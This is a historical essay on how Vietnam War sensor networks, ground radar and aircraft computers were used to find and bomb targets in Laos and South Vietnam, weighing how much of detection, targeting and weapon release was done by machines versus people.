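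Gatlin found that the lack of confirmation made the officers less willing to declare a target, especially when the sensors were noisy, and less confident in the targets they did declare. If anything, they had become too cautious, rather than simply approving whatever the machine produced. This caution did not help them distinguish trucks from thunderstorms.

A later Air Force study, from November 1969, was more favourable. It found that the analysts' truck counts were very close to those of pilots who had seen the same convoys, with a slight tendency to overcount the large ones. This is good evidence that the analysts could count trucks, but much weaker evidence of how often they reported trucks that did not exist, because the study compared counts only for convoys that a pilot had seen.

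### From pattern to report

Once an officer believed he had found trucks, the centre radioed a "Spotlight" report to the Airborne Battlefield Command and Control Center, a command post in a C-130 that managed the aircraft over Laos. The report gave the target's position, type, speed and direction. Caine describes the centre as passing on the most promising detections "for possible strike". The command post's staff then decided whether to send a forward air controller, an officer who searched for targets, usually from a light aircraft, and directed the strikes. If he found the trucks, he could call for an attack.

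The command post often did not act on the centre's reports. In the dry season of early 1968, the controllers had already found more trucks than the available aircraft could hit, and the staff did not want to pull controllers off a convoy they could see to investigate a pattern on a printout. A controller on his way to a reported position might also come across other trucks and attack those. From April 1968, the centre therefore reported only the larger groups, which gave its analysts more time for each.

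An ordinary sensor report was unlikely to lead to an explosion within five minutes of the first signal, the interval Edwards calls normal, because so many people were involved. The trucks had to pass several sensors before they produced a readable pattern, and then people had to interpret the pattern, radio the information and find an aircraft.

For about six months from October 1968, controllers at the centre directed many of the aircraft over part of the trail, working from a balcony in the control room. This put the people who ordered strikes in the same building as the analysts. The Air Force then concluded that the two groups did not need to be in the same place and gave the job back to the airborne command post. In late 1969 it began a separate scheme for timed strikes on moving trucks, in which a small team at the centre chose the time and place.

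### Truck parks and B-52 targets

The centre also used past signals to find parked trucks. Drivers hid their vehicles during the day, and in April 1968 the centre set up a group to work out where. The group kept records of the activations and plotted the traffic. If convoys regularly passed one string before dawn but never reached the next, for example, there was probably a truck park between them. The group checked suspected sites against other intelligence and sent the likely ones to the command post. These targets were good only from dawn to dusk, because the trucks moved on after dark. Combat Skyspot, the ground radar system, might direct aircraft to bomb them.

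A later programme, Traffic Analysis and Prediction, used the stored data to find supply dumps and bypasses and to avoid counting the same truck twice. The staff could also search KEYWORD, a computer file of intelligence from many sources, arranged by stretch of road and by map coordinates. It had about 24,000 entries by late 1971. By the end of 1969 the centre was developing every B-52 target in southern Laos. The B-52 was a heavy bomber that attacked whole areas from high altitude.

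This slower work seems to have produced more targets than the Spotlight reports. According to Caine, in the campaign of November 1968 to April 1969 the network helped to locate about 38 per cent of the truck parks that aircraft attacked but only 15 per cent of the trucks. The sensors did not necessarily find these targets unaided. Nalty writes that most of the information about the trail still came from people looking out of aircraft.

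People could also use the sensor readings to decide where to look. In December 1970, forward air controllers learned that sensors had picked up heavy traffic in their area, and they then found a large storage complex near Ban Bak, a deserted Laotian village. The controllers had to find the complex before anyone bombed it, although Vietnam War Commemoration presents the episode as a success for the network.

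Until July 1971, the centre used microphones to find areas worth investigating, then relied on photographs or observers to fix the point to bomb. That month, it began to allow strikes on some targets based on sound alone, under a scheme called acoustic targeting areas. As of that month, it had set up 27 such areas and called two strikes, with unknown results, according to *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*. A person still had to judge the sound, but nobody had to see the target, and the microphones could not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

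### Machine or person?

Up to the choice of target, the work on an ordinary report divided as follows:

| Step | What machines did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Seismic sensors registered tremors, and the computer counted and printed them | Officers and the ambassador decided where to place sensors, and specialists listened to the microphones |
| Identify | The computer arranged the signals by sensor and minute | A listener named the sound, and an officer judged whether the pattern meant trucks, how many and which way they were going |
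| Choose | The computer stored and retrieved past traffic and intelligence | The officer decided what to report, and the command post decided whether to send an aircraft |

Detection was therefore largely automatic, but people still identified the targets and chose which to attack. The officers depended on the machines for nearly everything they knew about a movement on the road, and usually could check it independently only through a microphone or a forward air controller. They hardly had to consider whether a truck belonged to the enemy, because the people who chose the roads had in effect decided that before it arrived.

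## How were trucks bombed at a time and place predicted by computer?

In November 1969 the Air Force began Commando Bolt, which came closer to automated fire control than anything else on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Its officers fixed spots on the road in advance for bombing moving trucks. A computer estimated when the trucks would reach one of these spots, and aircrews tried to arrive at the same moment. Ordinary sensor reports went to the airborne command post, whose staff decided whether to send someone to look. Under Commando Bolt, a three-man team at Nakhon Phanom read the sensors, chose the place and time, and spoke directly to the aircrews.

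The Air Force had tried parts of the method earlier that year. In March and April, analysts at the centre worked out where and when aircraft could intercept a convoy. The command post converted the map reference into LORAN coordinates, and two or more F-4s flew over the spot in single file, scattering baseball-sized bomblets. The Air Force suspended its LORAN strikes on 23 June because there were too few targets, according to Caine.

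### The team on the balcony

For Commando Bolt, officers at the centre picked busy roads leading into Laos from the Mu Gia and Ban Karai passes on the North Vietnamese border. Aircraft planted up to four strings of sensors along each chosen stretch, with about 660 feet (200 metres) between sensors. Microphones at the ends of the strings gave the earliest warning because they had a longer range. The staff then calculated the coordinates of several "desired mean points of impact", the spots on the road that the bombers would aim at.

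The three-man team worked on the balcony of the control room. One officer was a fighter pilot with the rank of major or above, who counted as a forward air controller although he directed aircraft from a building in Thailand. The other was a more junior intelligence officer who interpreted the sensor readings. Each officer had a display screen. Nalty describes the third man as an enlisted technician, who listened to the radio traffic, kept a log and told the airborne command post about the strikes.

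When sensors went off, the two officers discussed whether the signals were genuine. They could compare them with signals from other sensors, or ask an audio specialist to listen for an engine. If they decided the signals were genuine, they switched their screens to a map of that stretch of road. A mark known as the "worm" moved along the road at the speed the computer had calculated for the trucks. The screen also showed when the trucks were expected to reach each impact point, and the computer kept updating these times.

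Caine writes that the officers could "see" (his quotation marks) the trucks move in this way. They saw where the trucks ought to be. In his example, they conclude that a truck will reach LORAN point Echo at 36 minutes past the hour, and they call a strike for that place and time.

### Predicting the arrival

An anti-aircraft director predicted where a plane would be when the shell arrived. In Commando Bolt the place was already settled, so the computer had to predict the time:

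arrival time = time at the last sensor + (distance to the impact point ÷ speed)

Predicting a truck's position was easier than predicting a plane's, because a truck could only follow the road or leave it. But the prediction still depended on the truck keeping the same speed.

In a hypothetical case, a convoy takes 144 seconds to cover the 600 metres between two sensors, so it is moving at about 4.2 metres a second, or 15 kilometres an hour. The impact point is 1,500 metres beyond the second sensor. At that speed the trucks will reach it in six minutes, and the controller calls the strike for that time.

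The F-4s generally dropped cluster bombs, which covered a stretch about 3,000 feet (914 metres) long. If the crew centres this pattern on the impact point, it reaches about 457 metres in each direction along the road. A truck covers that distance in about 110 seconds, so the bombs can be that early or late and still catch it. Here is where the trucks would be when the bombs landed, if they changed speed just after the second sensor:

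| What the trucks do | Distance covered in six minutes | Position when the bombs land |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to 15 km/h | 1,500 m | At the impact point |
| Slow to 12 km/h | 1,200 m | 300 m short, inside the pattern |
| Slow to 10 km/h | 1,000 m | 500 m short, just outside it |
| Stop for two minutes, then continue at 15 km/h | 1,000 m | 500 m short, just outside it |
| Speed up to 20 km/h | 2,000 m | 500 m past, just outside it |
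| Park under trees after 800 m | 800 m | 700 m short, well outside it |

Small errors in the sensors' positions would not make the bombs miss. If the two sensors were actually 660 metres apart, the trucks would be 150 metres past the impact point when the bombs landed, still well inside the pattern. A long convoy would allow less error. To cover every truck in a 200-metre column, the bombs would have to land within about 85 seconds of its middle reaching the impact point.

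The team could also correct the prediction as the trucks moved. At 15 kilometres an hour, a truck within a string would pass a new sensor every 48 seconds. If the trucks had changed speed, the controller could tell the aircraft to drop long or short of the impact point. A truck that stopped one minute before the bombs landed would be 250 metres short, and the pattern would still cover it. The prediction was therefore weakest in the gaps between strings, where a driver could stop without the team knowing.

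In this example, the bombs land about eight and a half minutes after the first sensor goes off. Edwards's figure of five minutes or less is much more plausible here than for ordinary sensor reports, because the aircraft were already waiting nearby. They had four to six hours each night for these missions, and the Air Force kept other aircraft out of the airspace below 12,000 feet next to Ban Karai Pass. Even so, the team sometimes saw trucks on the screen when no aircraft were available, or had several aircraft circling when there were no trucks to bomb.

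### Reaching the point

The F-4 crews used LORAN to find the impact point. Ground stations far apart sent radio pulses at known intervals. The difference between the arrival times of two stations' pulses showed how much closer the aircraft was to one station than to the other, which placed it on a curve. A pulse from a third station gave a second curve, and the aircraft was where the two crossed. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so the timing had to be extremely precise.

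The controller radioed the impact point and time in code. The crew entered them into a small computer on the aircraft, which gave the course, height and speed that would put the bombs on the point as the trucks drove over it. LORAN needed at least 30 seconds of straight and level flight before release to give an accurate position. A jet at 500 knots covers nearly eight kilometres in that time, so the crew could make few late changes.

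One or two aircraft without LORAN usually followed the leader, each generally carrying twelve 500-pound bombs. A photograph caption in *Twenty Months In and Out-Country*, from the Air National Guard's 142nd Wing, describes how such pairs worked in bad weather. The second crew flew beside the LORAN aircraft and dropped their bombs when it did, so they did not have to find the target or calculate its position.

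In Edwards's account, by contrast, the computers at Nakhon Phanom could release the bombs while the pilot watched. Caine and Nalty both describe a controller talking to crews by radio, and neither mentions a link that let the centre's computer fly an aircraft or drop its bombs. Nalty does not say whether a crewman or the aircraft's own computer released the bombs from the leading F-4, but either way this happened on the aircraft, after the crew had entered the data and flown the approach.

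Crews of Navy and Marine A-6s could do more to find the trucks themselves, because their radar could pick out moving vehicles. They used the team's prediction to get near the convoy and the radar to locate it. Aircraft accompanying an A-6 could bomb on its signal, or by eye if the weather allowed. General David Jones, a former vice commander of the Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war over southern Laos, thought one A-6 was worth four of the Navy's simpler A-4s.

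Because the impact points were fixed, the North Vietnamese could learn where the aircraft kept coming and put guns there. They could also listen to the radio and work out what frequently repeated code words meant. In early January 1970 the Air Force introduced scrambled voice radio, and crews without it carried manual decoders. The threat from the guns fell so sharply that from late February the Navy and Marines sent these teams without escorts.

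### Bombing a zone

Brigadier General Evans explained this kind of attack to reporters in February 1971, saying that aircraft bombed "the zone we know the trucks to be in". Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as saying that the Americans could "never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets". He presented bombing a zone as an advantage because it let the Air Force hurt the enemy even under trees, in bad weather or at night.

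The cluster-bomb pattern reached about 1,100 feet to either side of the target and 3,000 feet along the road, an area of roughly 60 hectares. Anyone walking or sheltering there was in as much danger as the drivers. Evans's "know" was too strong, since the crew had only a prediction of where the trucks were. The bomblets' fragments were too light to do much to a truck except puncture its radiator, tyres or fuel tank. A 500-pound bomb could demolish a truck but needed almost a direct hit.

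Evans's description fits the LORAN crews best, since the A-6 crews at least had a radar echo from something moving. Under the same scheme, the Air Force also used slower aircraft whose crews looked for the trucks. The balcony team directed a forward air controller and two A-1 attack planes to an impact point, where an observer searched for the convoy through a night-vision scope. If he found it, his pilot marked it with rockets for the A-1s, then dropped flares if the rockets did not show them the target. These crews could check the prediction before anyone attacked, but weather and anti-aircraft fire often kept them away from the busiest roads.

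In January 1970 the Air Force tested a portable sensor receiver in the forward air controller's aircraft, an OV-10. *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses* reports that over ten days the crews recorded 31 patterns that suggested trucks, checked 15 of them and sighted a total of 31 trucks. One person could now read the signals and then look at the road, which no one on the balcony could do. But the navigator already had to keep the aircraft over the road and search the road through the scope. The centre's staff decided that the receiver was not worth the extra work and the estimated $300,000 cost of equipping the fleet.

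Crews could seldom see what a LORAN or A-6 strike had achieved. For strikes up to 14 January 1970, 64 per cent of the results were unobserved. The sensors sometimes detected activity afterwards, but the staff could not easily tell whether trucks, people or exploding bombs had caused it.

### Who could authorise a strike in Laos

The American ambassador to Laos had the main say over where aircraft could bomb there and under what conditions. William Sullivan held the post until early 1969, and G. McMurtrie Godley took over in June. Sullivan wanted to keep Prince Souvanna Phouma's officially neutral government in power, so he tried to keep the bombing away from civilians and friendly troops and to keep American involvement out of the news.

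By 1968 southern Laos had four zones with different rules. Sullivan regarded the one along the South Vietnamese border as "to all intents and purposes" a free-fire zone, where crews could attack without further clearance except near suspected prison camps. Elsewhere, they might need a forward air controller to direct the attack, or the embassy's approval of the particular target. Even in the free-fire zone, the Air Force had sometimes insisted on a controller in case crews strayed into an area with stricter rules. General George Brown, who commanded the Seventh Air Force from August 1968, said that pilots "are not able to see neat lines on the ground."

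Sullivan and Brown met in September 1968 to clear up the confusion, and Sullivan began relaxing his rules. By the end of the following dry season, crews could attack targets within 200 yards of many of the main supply roads without a forward air controller. Sullivan also began accepting LORAN for attacks at night and in bad weather. In April 1969 officials divided the region into an eastern sector, with looser rules, and a stricter western one. From that September, aircraft with all-weather bombing equipment could attack any worthwhile target in the eastern sector, at any distance from a road, and LORAN or radar could replace the forward air controller.

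That substitution removed an important check. A forward air controller could see whether there were trucks at the target and whether there was a village beside them. LORAN showed a crew its own position but not who was below. The embassy dealt with this risk with maps and minimum distances, which protected people only if it knew where they were. Sullivan required A-6 crews to stay at least 500 yards plus their average bombing error from inhabited villages, because small villages often did not appear on the radar that showed them the trucks. Near known prison camps, crews bombing by instruments had to stay 3,000 yards away, a limit that officials later cut to 1,000.

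The embassy did not direct individual missions. The Seventh Air Force in Saigon assigned the aircraft, and the airborne command post usually directed them once they were over Laos. Deitchman complained in March 1968 that this arrangement left the sensor network as a sophisticated way of finding targets for ordinary air strikes. The Jason scientists had wanted one organisation to both find and attack the trucks.

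General William Momyer, General Brown's predecessor, disagreed. He admitted it was a "paradox" that the centre controlled no aircraft to attack its own targets, but he wanted to be able to send every available aircraft to an emergency such as Khe Sanh. He also had reason to fear a precedent, because the Marines had just lost control of their squadrons to him and wanted it back. John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, sided with Deitchman and suggested giving the centre an operational role, an idea that Air Force Secretary Harold Brown backed.

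On 22 October 1968 the computer centre began directing aircraft over two sectors of the trail, with its officers giving the orders, and it soon took on a larger area. It had no permanent force of its own. Some aircraft arrived with targets the Seventh Air Force had assigned, and the centre could not divert them. Others arrived with no fixed target, and the centre's officers used the sensor data to choose one. The centre also had forward air controllers to direct the attacks.

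The arrangement started badly. On its third day the controllers had more aircraft than they could handle, partly because the Seventh Air Force was still sending them in large waves. The controllers improved with practice, but by the last weeks of the campaign they were again passing their instructions through the airborne command post. On 13 April 1969 the Air Force formally returned control to the command post.

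The finding that controllers and analysts could work apart was one of several reasons for the change. As the fighting moved south, mountains blocked the centre's radio signals to low-flying aircraft, while the command post was high enough to reach them. A gunship crew flying along the trail might have to report to one controller after another. Pilots also preferred to deal with the command post, where they normally spoke to other fliers. Jones thought the "sensor business" was "trying to run the show" and giving too little weight to what forward air controllers saw.

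Colonel Lee Burcham, the centre's chief of targets, disagreed, calling the command post one of the "great bottlenecks" of the air campaign. None of these reasons was an objection to letting a computer decide whom to kill, though Jones came close to the critics' concern when he complained that officers were relying too heavily on one kind of evidence.

Commando Bolt gave the centre back some of this authority seven months later. The command post still coordinated the traffic, but the balcony team called the strikes. Under the rules for the eastern sector, the team did not need Vientiane's approval for each convoy, because the ambassador had agreed in advance to attacks on any traffic the sensors found there.

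Two officers therefore decided whether to make each attack, usually within a few minutes. They did more than approve the computer's output, because they could reject a doubtful signal, wait for another sensor or ask someone to listen to a microphone. The crew of a LORAN aircraft could refuse to drop the bombs, but they had only a set of coordinates and a time on which to base that decision.

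## How far did computers aim and release weapons from aircraft?

The crew of a LORAN F-4 over Laos entered the target into a computer on their own aircraft. Under Combat Skyspot, which the Air Force began using in South Vietnam on 1 April 1966, the computer was on the ground, up to about 150 nautical miles from the aircraft. A controller sitting beside the computer told the pilot by radio what course to fly, then counted down to release. The pilot did not need to see the target or know what it was.

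Durkee's Project CHECO report *Combat Skyspot* (1967) traces the need for the system to the loss of A Shau, a Special Forces camp in a valley in the north of South Vietnam. Communist troops attacked the camp in March 1966 under cloud only 300 to 500 feet above the ground. The few aircraft that got below the cloud had too little room to attack properly, and the camp fell.

### A practice radar in reverse

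The Air Force already had most of the equipment it needed to direct bombing from the ground. Strategic Air Command, which ran the B-52 bombers, tested its crews with simulated bombing runs. A ground radar tracked the aircraft, and a computer calculated where a bomb would have landed if the crew had dropped one. In 1965 the Air Force tried reversing the calculation on a range in Texas. The computer started from the target and found the point in the sky at which an F-100 fighter had to release a live bomb.

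The computer needed the target's coordinates, the wind, the temperature, the aircraft's height and speed, and the ballistics of the bomb. The way the bomb left the aircraft also mattered. A B-52's bombs simply fell from their racks, while an F-100 pushed its bombs away, so each needed different settings. Leaving out air resistance, the main sum is short:

distance before the target = ground speed × time of fall

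From 20,000 feet, a bomb takes about 35 seconds to fall. An aircraft flying at 400 knots covers about 206 metres a second, so it must release the bomb roughly 7.3 kilometres before the target. If the crew releases it half a second late, the bomb lands about 100 metres past the target.

During a run, the radar followed the aircraft automatically and a pen traced its path on a plotting board. Instruments showed the controller the aircraft's speed, height and heading. The computer did the aiming, but the controller read the corrections to the pilot, counted down and said "hack", and a crew member released the bombs by hand. The controller was supposed to cancel the run if the pilot could not hold the course. At 20,000 feet, a heading error of one degree could move a bomb by 350 feet.

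By August 1967 there were five of these radars in South Vietnam and one at Nakhon Phanom. F-100s and B-52s used them most. Edwards may have meant the Nakhon Phanom radar when he described computers there releasing bombs, but in Durkee's account the crews it directed also released their own bombs.

### Silence as approval

The controller did not choose the target either. For a planned strike, a Direct Air Support Center, which handled requests from the ground forces, sent in the coordinates and the direction of attack. If friendly troops were nearby, it also gave their distance and direction from the target. The Seventh Air Force then assigned the aircraft.

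Any level of command could send an urgent request to the support centre by the fastest available means. The brigade and division headquarters in between listened in, and each could approve or refuse the request. If a headquarters said nothing on the radio, that counted as approval under the rules, and the support centre asked the Seventh Air Force to send aircraft.

The radio procedure raised the same difficulty as a machine that acts unless somebody objects, though no computer was involved. An officer at division might have kept silent because he agreed, was busy or had missed the message. The rule made sense for troops under attack, who could not wait for three headquarters to reply. But it also allowed a strike to go ahead when only the unit that wanted it and the offices that arranged it had actively approved it.

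Radar could also replace an observer at short notice. The Seventh Air Force marked some strikes "Combat Skyspot Alternate", meaning that the radar site could direct the attack if cloud kept the forward air controller from seeing the target. Each day it gave the sites a list of spare targets for aircraft that could not reach their own. A pilot might therefore bomb a target he knew only as a heading and a countdown.

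The American command used radar to keep aircraft from straying into Cambodia. Aircraft could attack within 5,000 metres of the border only under Combat Skyspot radar control, unless troops were in contact with the enemy or under fire from the border zone. This protected Cambodia only if the target coordinates were in Vietnam, and officers later falsified the records of radar-directed raids on the Cambodian side.

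### Misses and mistakes

The bombs usually landed close to where the computer had aimed them. In a sample from October 1966 to January 1967, mostly F-100s bombing from 20,000 feet, forward air controllers judged that 80 per cent of the bombs fell within 300 feet of the target and 96 per cent within 1,000 feet. The worst miss was 3,000 feet. Porter (1970), in *Second Generation Weaponry in SEA*, explains that some scatter was unavoidable because an unforecast wind or a slightly bent fin could change an unguided bomb's path, however carefully the crew released it.

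Most of the accuracy figures came from the radar sites. A site compared the point where the aircraft had released its bombs with the point the computer had calculated, so it could score a strike without anyone observing where the bombs landed. The sites' average errors from November 1966 to April 1967 ranged from 222 to 322 feet. For strikes that both a site and a forward air controller scored, the two scores Durkee lists sometimes differ by as much as 1,000 feet. In one set of trials with 90 bombs, the average miss was 440 feet according to the site, 470 according to the controller and 570 according to photographs.

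Aircraft normally had to bomb at least 1,000 metres (about 3,280 feet) from friendly troops, unless the ground commander specifically accepted less. This distance was slightly more than the worst miss in the sample. Durkee thought it might be too cautious, because it was based on the first tests in Texas and accuracy had improved since. It probably was too cautious as a margin for stray bombs, but the accidents he describes happened because somebody had the wrong position for the target or the troops.

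On 9 March 1967 a ground commander asked for radar strikes on a fortified, booby-trapped area that he wanted to investigate. His men were inside it because of a navigational error. The forward air controller had not flown over them, partly because of low cloud and partly to avoid giving away their position. The bombs fell on the correct coordinates and caused 15 casualties among the friendly troops.

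Five weeks later, a staff officer decoding a request from the 25th Infantry Division wrote the map letters XS instead of XT. The Seventh Air Force decoded the same request correctly and approved it. On the morning of the strike, a man at the radar site followed procedure and called the support centre to confirm the target. The centre had the wrong version and gave him XS, so the site recomputed, and two F-100s dropped eight 750-pound bombs on the town of Ben Tre. Durkee puts the error at 10,000 metres, but neighbouring letter squares on the military grid are 100 kilometres apart, so he probably left out a zero.

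Also in April, two men at a site separately converted a target's coordinates to compare answers. Both made the same mistake, and the bombs landed about 11,000 metres from the target. The sites' own scoring could not have revealed any of these three mistakes, because it measured only whether the aircraft had released its bombs at the point the computer had calculated.

The Air Force responded by adding human checks. Controllers had to plot the computer's settings on a map, which would show any error above 2,000 feet. After the March accident, a forward air controller had to fly over the friendly troops and locate them before anyone could request a strike. The rule was sensible but hard to follow in the bad weather for which the Air Force had introduced the system.

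### The Marines' radar

The Marines had a similar radar, the TPQ-10, with a range of about 50 nautical miles, at five sites in the north of South Vietnam. It replaced the MPQ-14, which the Marines had first used in the Korean War. The older radar could work without the controller's "hack". It tracked the aircraft, computed a course to the target and "automatically" commanded the release of the bomb, according to a military handbook, *MIL-HDBK-162A* (1965).

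The TPQ-10 could probably also send steering and release signals straight to the autopilot and the bomb racks, since its designers intended it for aircraft that carried matching control equipment. In normal operation, though, a controller read the headings and corrections to the pilot over the radio, much as Air Force controllers did. It is uncertain whether any crew in Vietnam let the radar fly the aircraft and drop the bombs.

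If the radar released the bombs automatically in some cases, it would have removed the half-second a pilot took to hear the release command and press a button. That would have made the bombing more accurate and taken away the crew's last routine action. It would not have changed the choice of target, which people on the ground had made before the run began.

### Gunships

Some aircraft carried their own sensors and computers, so their crews could look for targets as well as hit them. The gunships were transport aircraft with guns that fired from the left side. The pilot flew a continuous left-hand circle, which kept the guns pointing at one spot on the ground. The first gunship, the AC-47, depended on flares and on the pilot's skill in allowing for the wind. The AC-130, which the Air Force first tried in combat in 1967, added night sensors and a fire-control computer.

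Neuberger (1973), in *The Enhanced Gunship Firing Capability*, an essay by an Army officer, describes the aiming as a loop:

1. An operator kept a sensor pointed at the target.
2. The computer read the sensor's angle, corrected it for the wind and for any misalignment of the guns, and worked out how the aircraft had to fly for the shells to hit.
3. The pilot saw the answer as a moving circle on a gunsight beside him, and steered until it lined up with a fixed mark that stood for the guns.
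4. The turn changed the angle between the aircraft and the target, so the operator and the computer adjusted again.

The pilot's steering was therefore part of the aiming mechanism, rather like the handwheels turned by the men inside the T-6 director. The early analog computers worked only for a few preset speeds, heights and angles of bank. *AC 119K Stinger* (2020) notes that if enemy fire forced an AC-119, a smaller gunship, to a very different height, the crew might have to reprogram the computer before continuing. A digital computer, which the Air Force tested on one AC-130 from December 1969, removed this limit.

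The crew still chose the target. *Fixed Wing Gunships in SEA* (Cole, 1971) quotes an official description in which the sensor operators found and tracked targets and advised "which one to attack". The aircraft commander followed the gunsight, the copilot watched the power and the angle of bank, and another man leaned out of the back to look for anti-aircraft fire.

Cole describes the pilot as firing the guns throughout, but his specifications for the AC-119K list three ways of firing, "fully auto, auto, manual", without explaining them. In "fully auto", the computer may have fired as soon as the circle and the mark were close enough together. Even if so, it could have fired only at something an operator was tracking, and only while the pilot held the aircraft in the turn.

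The best evidence of how crews identified their targets comes from the dry season of 1970–71. By then the AC-130s carried Black Crow, an airborne ignition detector that worked through cloud and leaves. Black Crow was the first sensor to detect 10,449 trucks, about 60 per cent of those the crews reported, but crews used it to aim at only 32. For the other 15,000 or so, they switched to a sensor that showed an image of either heat or amplified faint light. Crews therefore almost always had an image of the target before they fired, unlike Skyspot pilots or the officers reading sensor printouts at Nakhon Phanom.

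Gunships could also fire at a target that their sensors were not tracking. Friendly troops carried a small radio beacon and reported the enemy's distance and direction from it. The sensors tracked the beacon while the computer aimed at the reported position. On 2 June 1971 an AC-130 above solid cloud in northern Laos fired in this way at targets 400 to 1,000 metres from a guide on the ground, call sign Hunter, who told the crew after each pass that the fire was good. The newest beacon could transmit the distance and direction in code, so the crew did not have to speak to the troops they were supporting.

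To reduce the risk to the troops, the gunship had a screen that showed their position at the centre of a circle, and the crew could fire only outside the circle. According to Neuberger, a fault in any part of the system meant "no fire". The beacons caused many problems, mainly because too few soldiers knew how to use them and spare parts were scarce. But whoever carried one could often see the target and correct the aim, and the crew knew where he was. Under Combat Skyspot, the men bombing a target might have only a set of coordinates for it.

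### The B-57G

The Air Force wanted an aircraft faster than a gunship to use over heavily defended roads. In November 1966 General Momyer of the Seventh Air Force said his main problem was finding "a substitute for the eyeball" that would also signal to the pilot when to drop his weapons. In 1968 Westinghouse agreed to convert sixteen B-57 jet bombers for $78.3 million.

*The B-57G*, an official history (Pfau and Greenhalgh 1978), describes the attack sequence the Air Force specified for the aircraft. The pilot would fly along a road at 250 knots while a sensor operator searched with a radar that picked out moving objects. When the radar detected something, the operator would identify it with a television camera or heat sensor, then start the automatic weapon delivery. He could track the target by hand or let the computer track it. He would choose the weapon, and the computer would release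 it at the right moment. The crew could override the computer at every important stage.

The B-57G specification was the clearest plan in the war for a computer to drop a bomb by itself. The operator still had to identify the target and start the process, so the computer would have controlled only the moment of release. The specification shows what the Air Force asked for, but crews may have worked differently in practice. B-57Gs flew 1,202 missions over Laos in the 1970–71 dry season.

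The B-57G's crew had little time to find and attack a truck. The Air Force wanted them to destroy it on the first pass, whereas a gunship crew could go round again. At 250 knots, the B-57G covered almost eight kilometres a minute. Wolk (1970) reports in *USAF Plans and Policies* that three earlier B-57s with night television had done poorly over Laos in 1968, mainly because they flew too fast for their crews to identify what they saw. The B-57G's radar was supposed to give the operator earlier warning.

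### Bombs that steered themselves

Guided weapons automated the aim after release as well. Walleye, which the Air Force first used in August 1967, was a glide bomb with a television camera in its nose. The pilot found the target by eye and on a screen, locked the camera on to it and released the bomb. The bomb then steered itself towards the patch of contrast the camera had locked on to, while the aircraft turned away. In the first attack, two Walleyes released from about five miles away hit almost the same spot on a ferry pier in North Vietnam. Six days later, one hit a bridge and another drifted off and struck a tree 100 feet beyond it, showing that the tracker could lose the pilot's chosen target.

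Laser-guided bombs allowed one crew to aim and another to release the bomb. In February 1971, an AC-130 crew pointed a laser at an anti-aircraft gun in Laos, and a bomb from an accompanying F-4 followed the reflected light and destroyed the gun.

### What the crew could know

A more automatic weapon did not necessarily leave its crew knowing less about the target:

| System | What the crew had to go on | Who picked the target | What set off the release |
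|---|---|---|---|
| Combat Skyspot | Headings and a countdown | Ground commanders and air staff | The crew, on the controller's signal |
| TPQ-10 | Headings by radio | Ground commanders and air staff | The crew, or possibly the radar |
| AC-130 with its own sensors | A picture, for as many circles as they needed | The sensor operators and the aircraft commander | The pilot, or possibly the computer |
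| AC-130 with a beacon | A distance and direction from friendly troops | The troops on the ground | The pilot, or possibly the computer |
| B-57G, as specified | A radar echo, then a picture, on one fast pass | The sensor operator | The computer, once the operator had started it |
| Walleye | The target itself and a television picture | The pilot | The pilot |

With Combat Skyspot, a person still released the weapons but had almost no information on which to base a decision. The crew of a B-57G might let a computer release its weapons, but they had a chance to see a truck first and call off the attack.

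Crews could see a truck or boat on their sensors without knowing whose it was. In August 1968 the Air Force sent two C-123 transports with night television, heat sensors and radar to South Korea to look for North Korean boats landing agents. In 28 flights the crews had no trouble detecting boats, but according to Wolk, they could not tell which of the hundreds they found were North Korean.

The picture was also useful only if the person looking at it was willing to speak up. When the South Vietnamese air force began taking over the AC-119G in 1971, its aircraft commanders had thousands of flying hours, but several navigators had none. An American adviser said the South Vietnamese believed that "the pilot is the boss", and Cole reports that the navigators were reluctant to contradict their pilots about what a target was.

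## How were sensors, artillery and mines used on the ground?

The siege of Khe Sanh, which began in January 1968, was the sensors' first test in battle. The North Vietnamese mostly stayed hidden in the hills and forest around the Marine base, so the Air Force dropped sensors there that it had intended for the foot trails in Laos. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower at Khe Sanh* puts the number of sensors dropped at more than 250.

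Signals from the sensors at Khe Sanh went to Nakhon Phanom, like those from the trail. The centre there sent its findings to Saigon, where General Momyer had 200 people tracking the besiegers. From there the reports went to the marines' fire support centre, in a bunker at Khe Sanh.

A targeting officer in the bunker turned these reports into map coordinates. He estimated the men's rough direction and speed from a series of activations, compared this with other intelligence, such as reconnaissance reports and what prisoners had said, and chose a block of ground to hit. He could not rely on the position of the activated sensor alone, because crews had dropped the sensors in a hurry and nobody knew exactly where each one lay. The men who had set it off would also have moved on before the guns were ready.

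If a column of soldiers set off one sensor and, nine minutes later, another 300 metres further on, it was moving at about 33 metres a minute, or 2 kilometres an hour. The marines had a standard attack that combined artillery and aircraft, covered a square 500 metres across and took ten minutes to arrange. In that time the column would walk another 330 metres, so the officer would centre the square that far past the second sensor. A larger version covered 500 by 1,000 metres but took 45 minutes, by which time the column should have gone 1,500 metres. If it walked a quarter slower than expected, it would be 375 metres short of the centre, still inside the area if the long side lay along its path. If it rested for 20 minutes, it would be about 670 metres short and outside the area. Men on foot could also leave the path, which trucks usually could not do.

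The guns themselves were much quicker. *Operation NIAGARA*, an account of the battle, describes how Colonel David Lownds, the base commander, would walk into the bunker, point to a spot on the wall map and tell the artillery to hit it. The first round was usually on its way in less than 40 seconds. Most of the delay therefore came from locating the enemy.

According to Caine, the sensors went off so often, mainly because of American shells and bombs, that the officers at Nakhon Phanom could not log every activation. The staff found ways to screen out some of these false signals, but heavier American fire gave them more to sort through.

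Commanders still praised the centre's work at Khe Sanh. Momyer called it "highly successful", and an official evaluation credited the centre with helping to direct the strikes that "broke the siege and destroyed the besieging forces". Caine took both quotations from a recommendation that the centre's staff receive a decoration, a kind of document unlikely to include criticism. The marines were more measured, crediting the sensors with about 40 per cent of the intelligence available to their fire support centre.

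Deciding who was an enemy was also easy at Khe Sanh. It was far from any large town, in an area less crowded than most of South Vietnam, and the marines assumed that anything moving outside the wire was hostile. Their fire support centre could approve every attack itself.

### Firing on an activation

In April 1968 the American command in Vietnam received orders to work with General Starbird's organisation on a plan for using the sensors throughout the country. Army and marine units put them along infiltration routes and around bases. Most units read them with a receiver that a soldier could carry.

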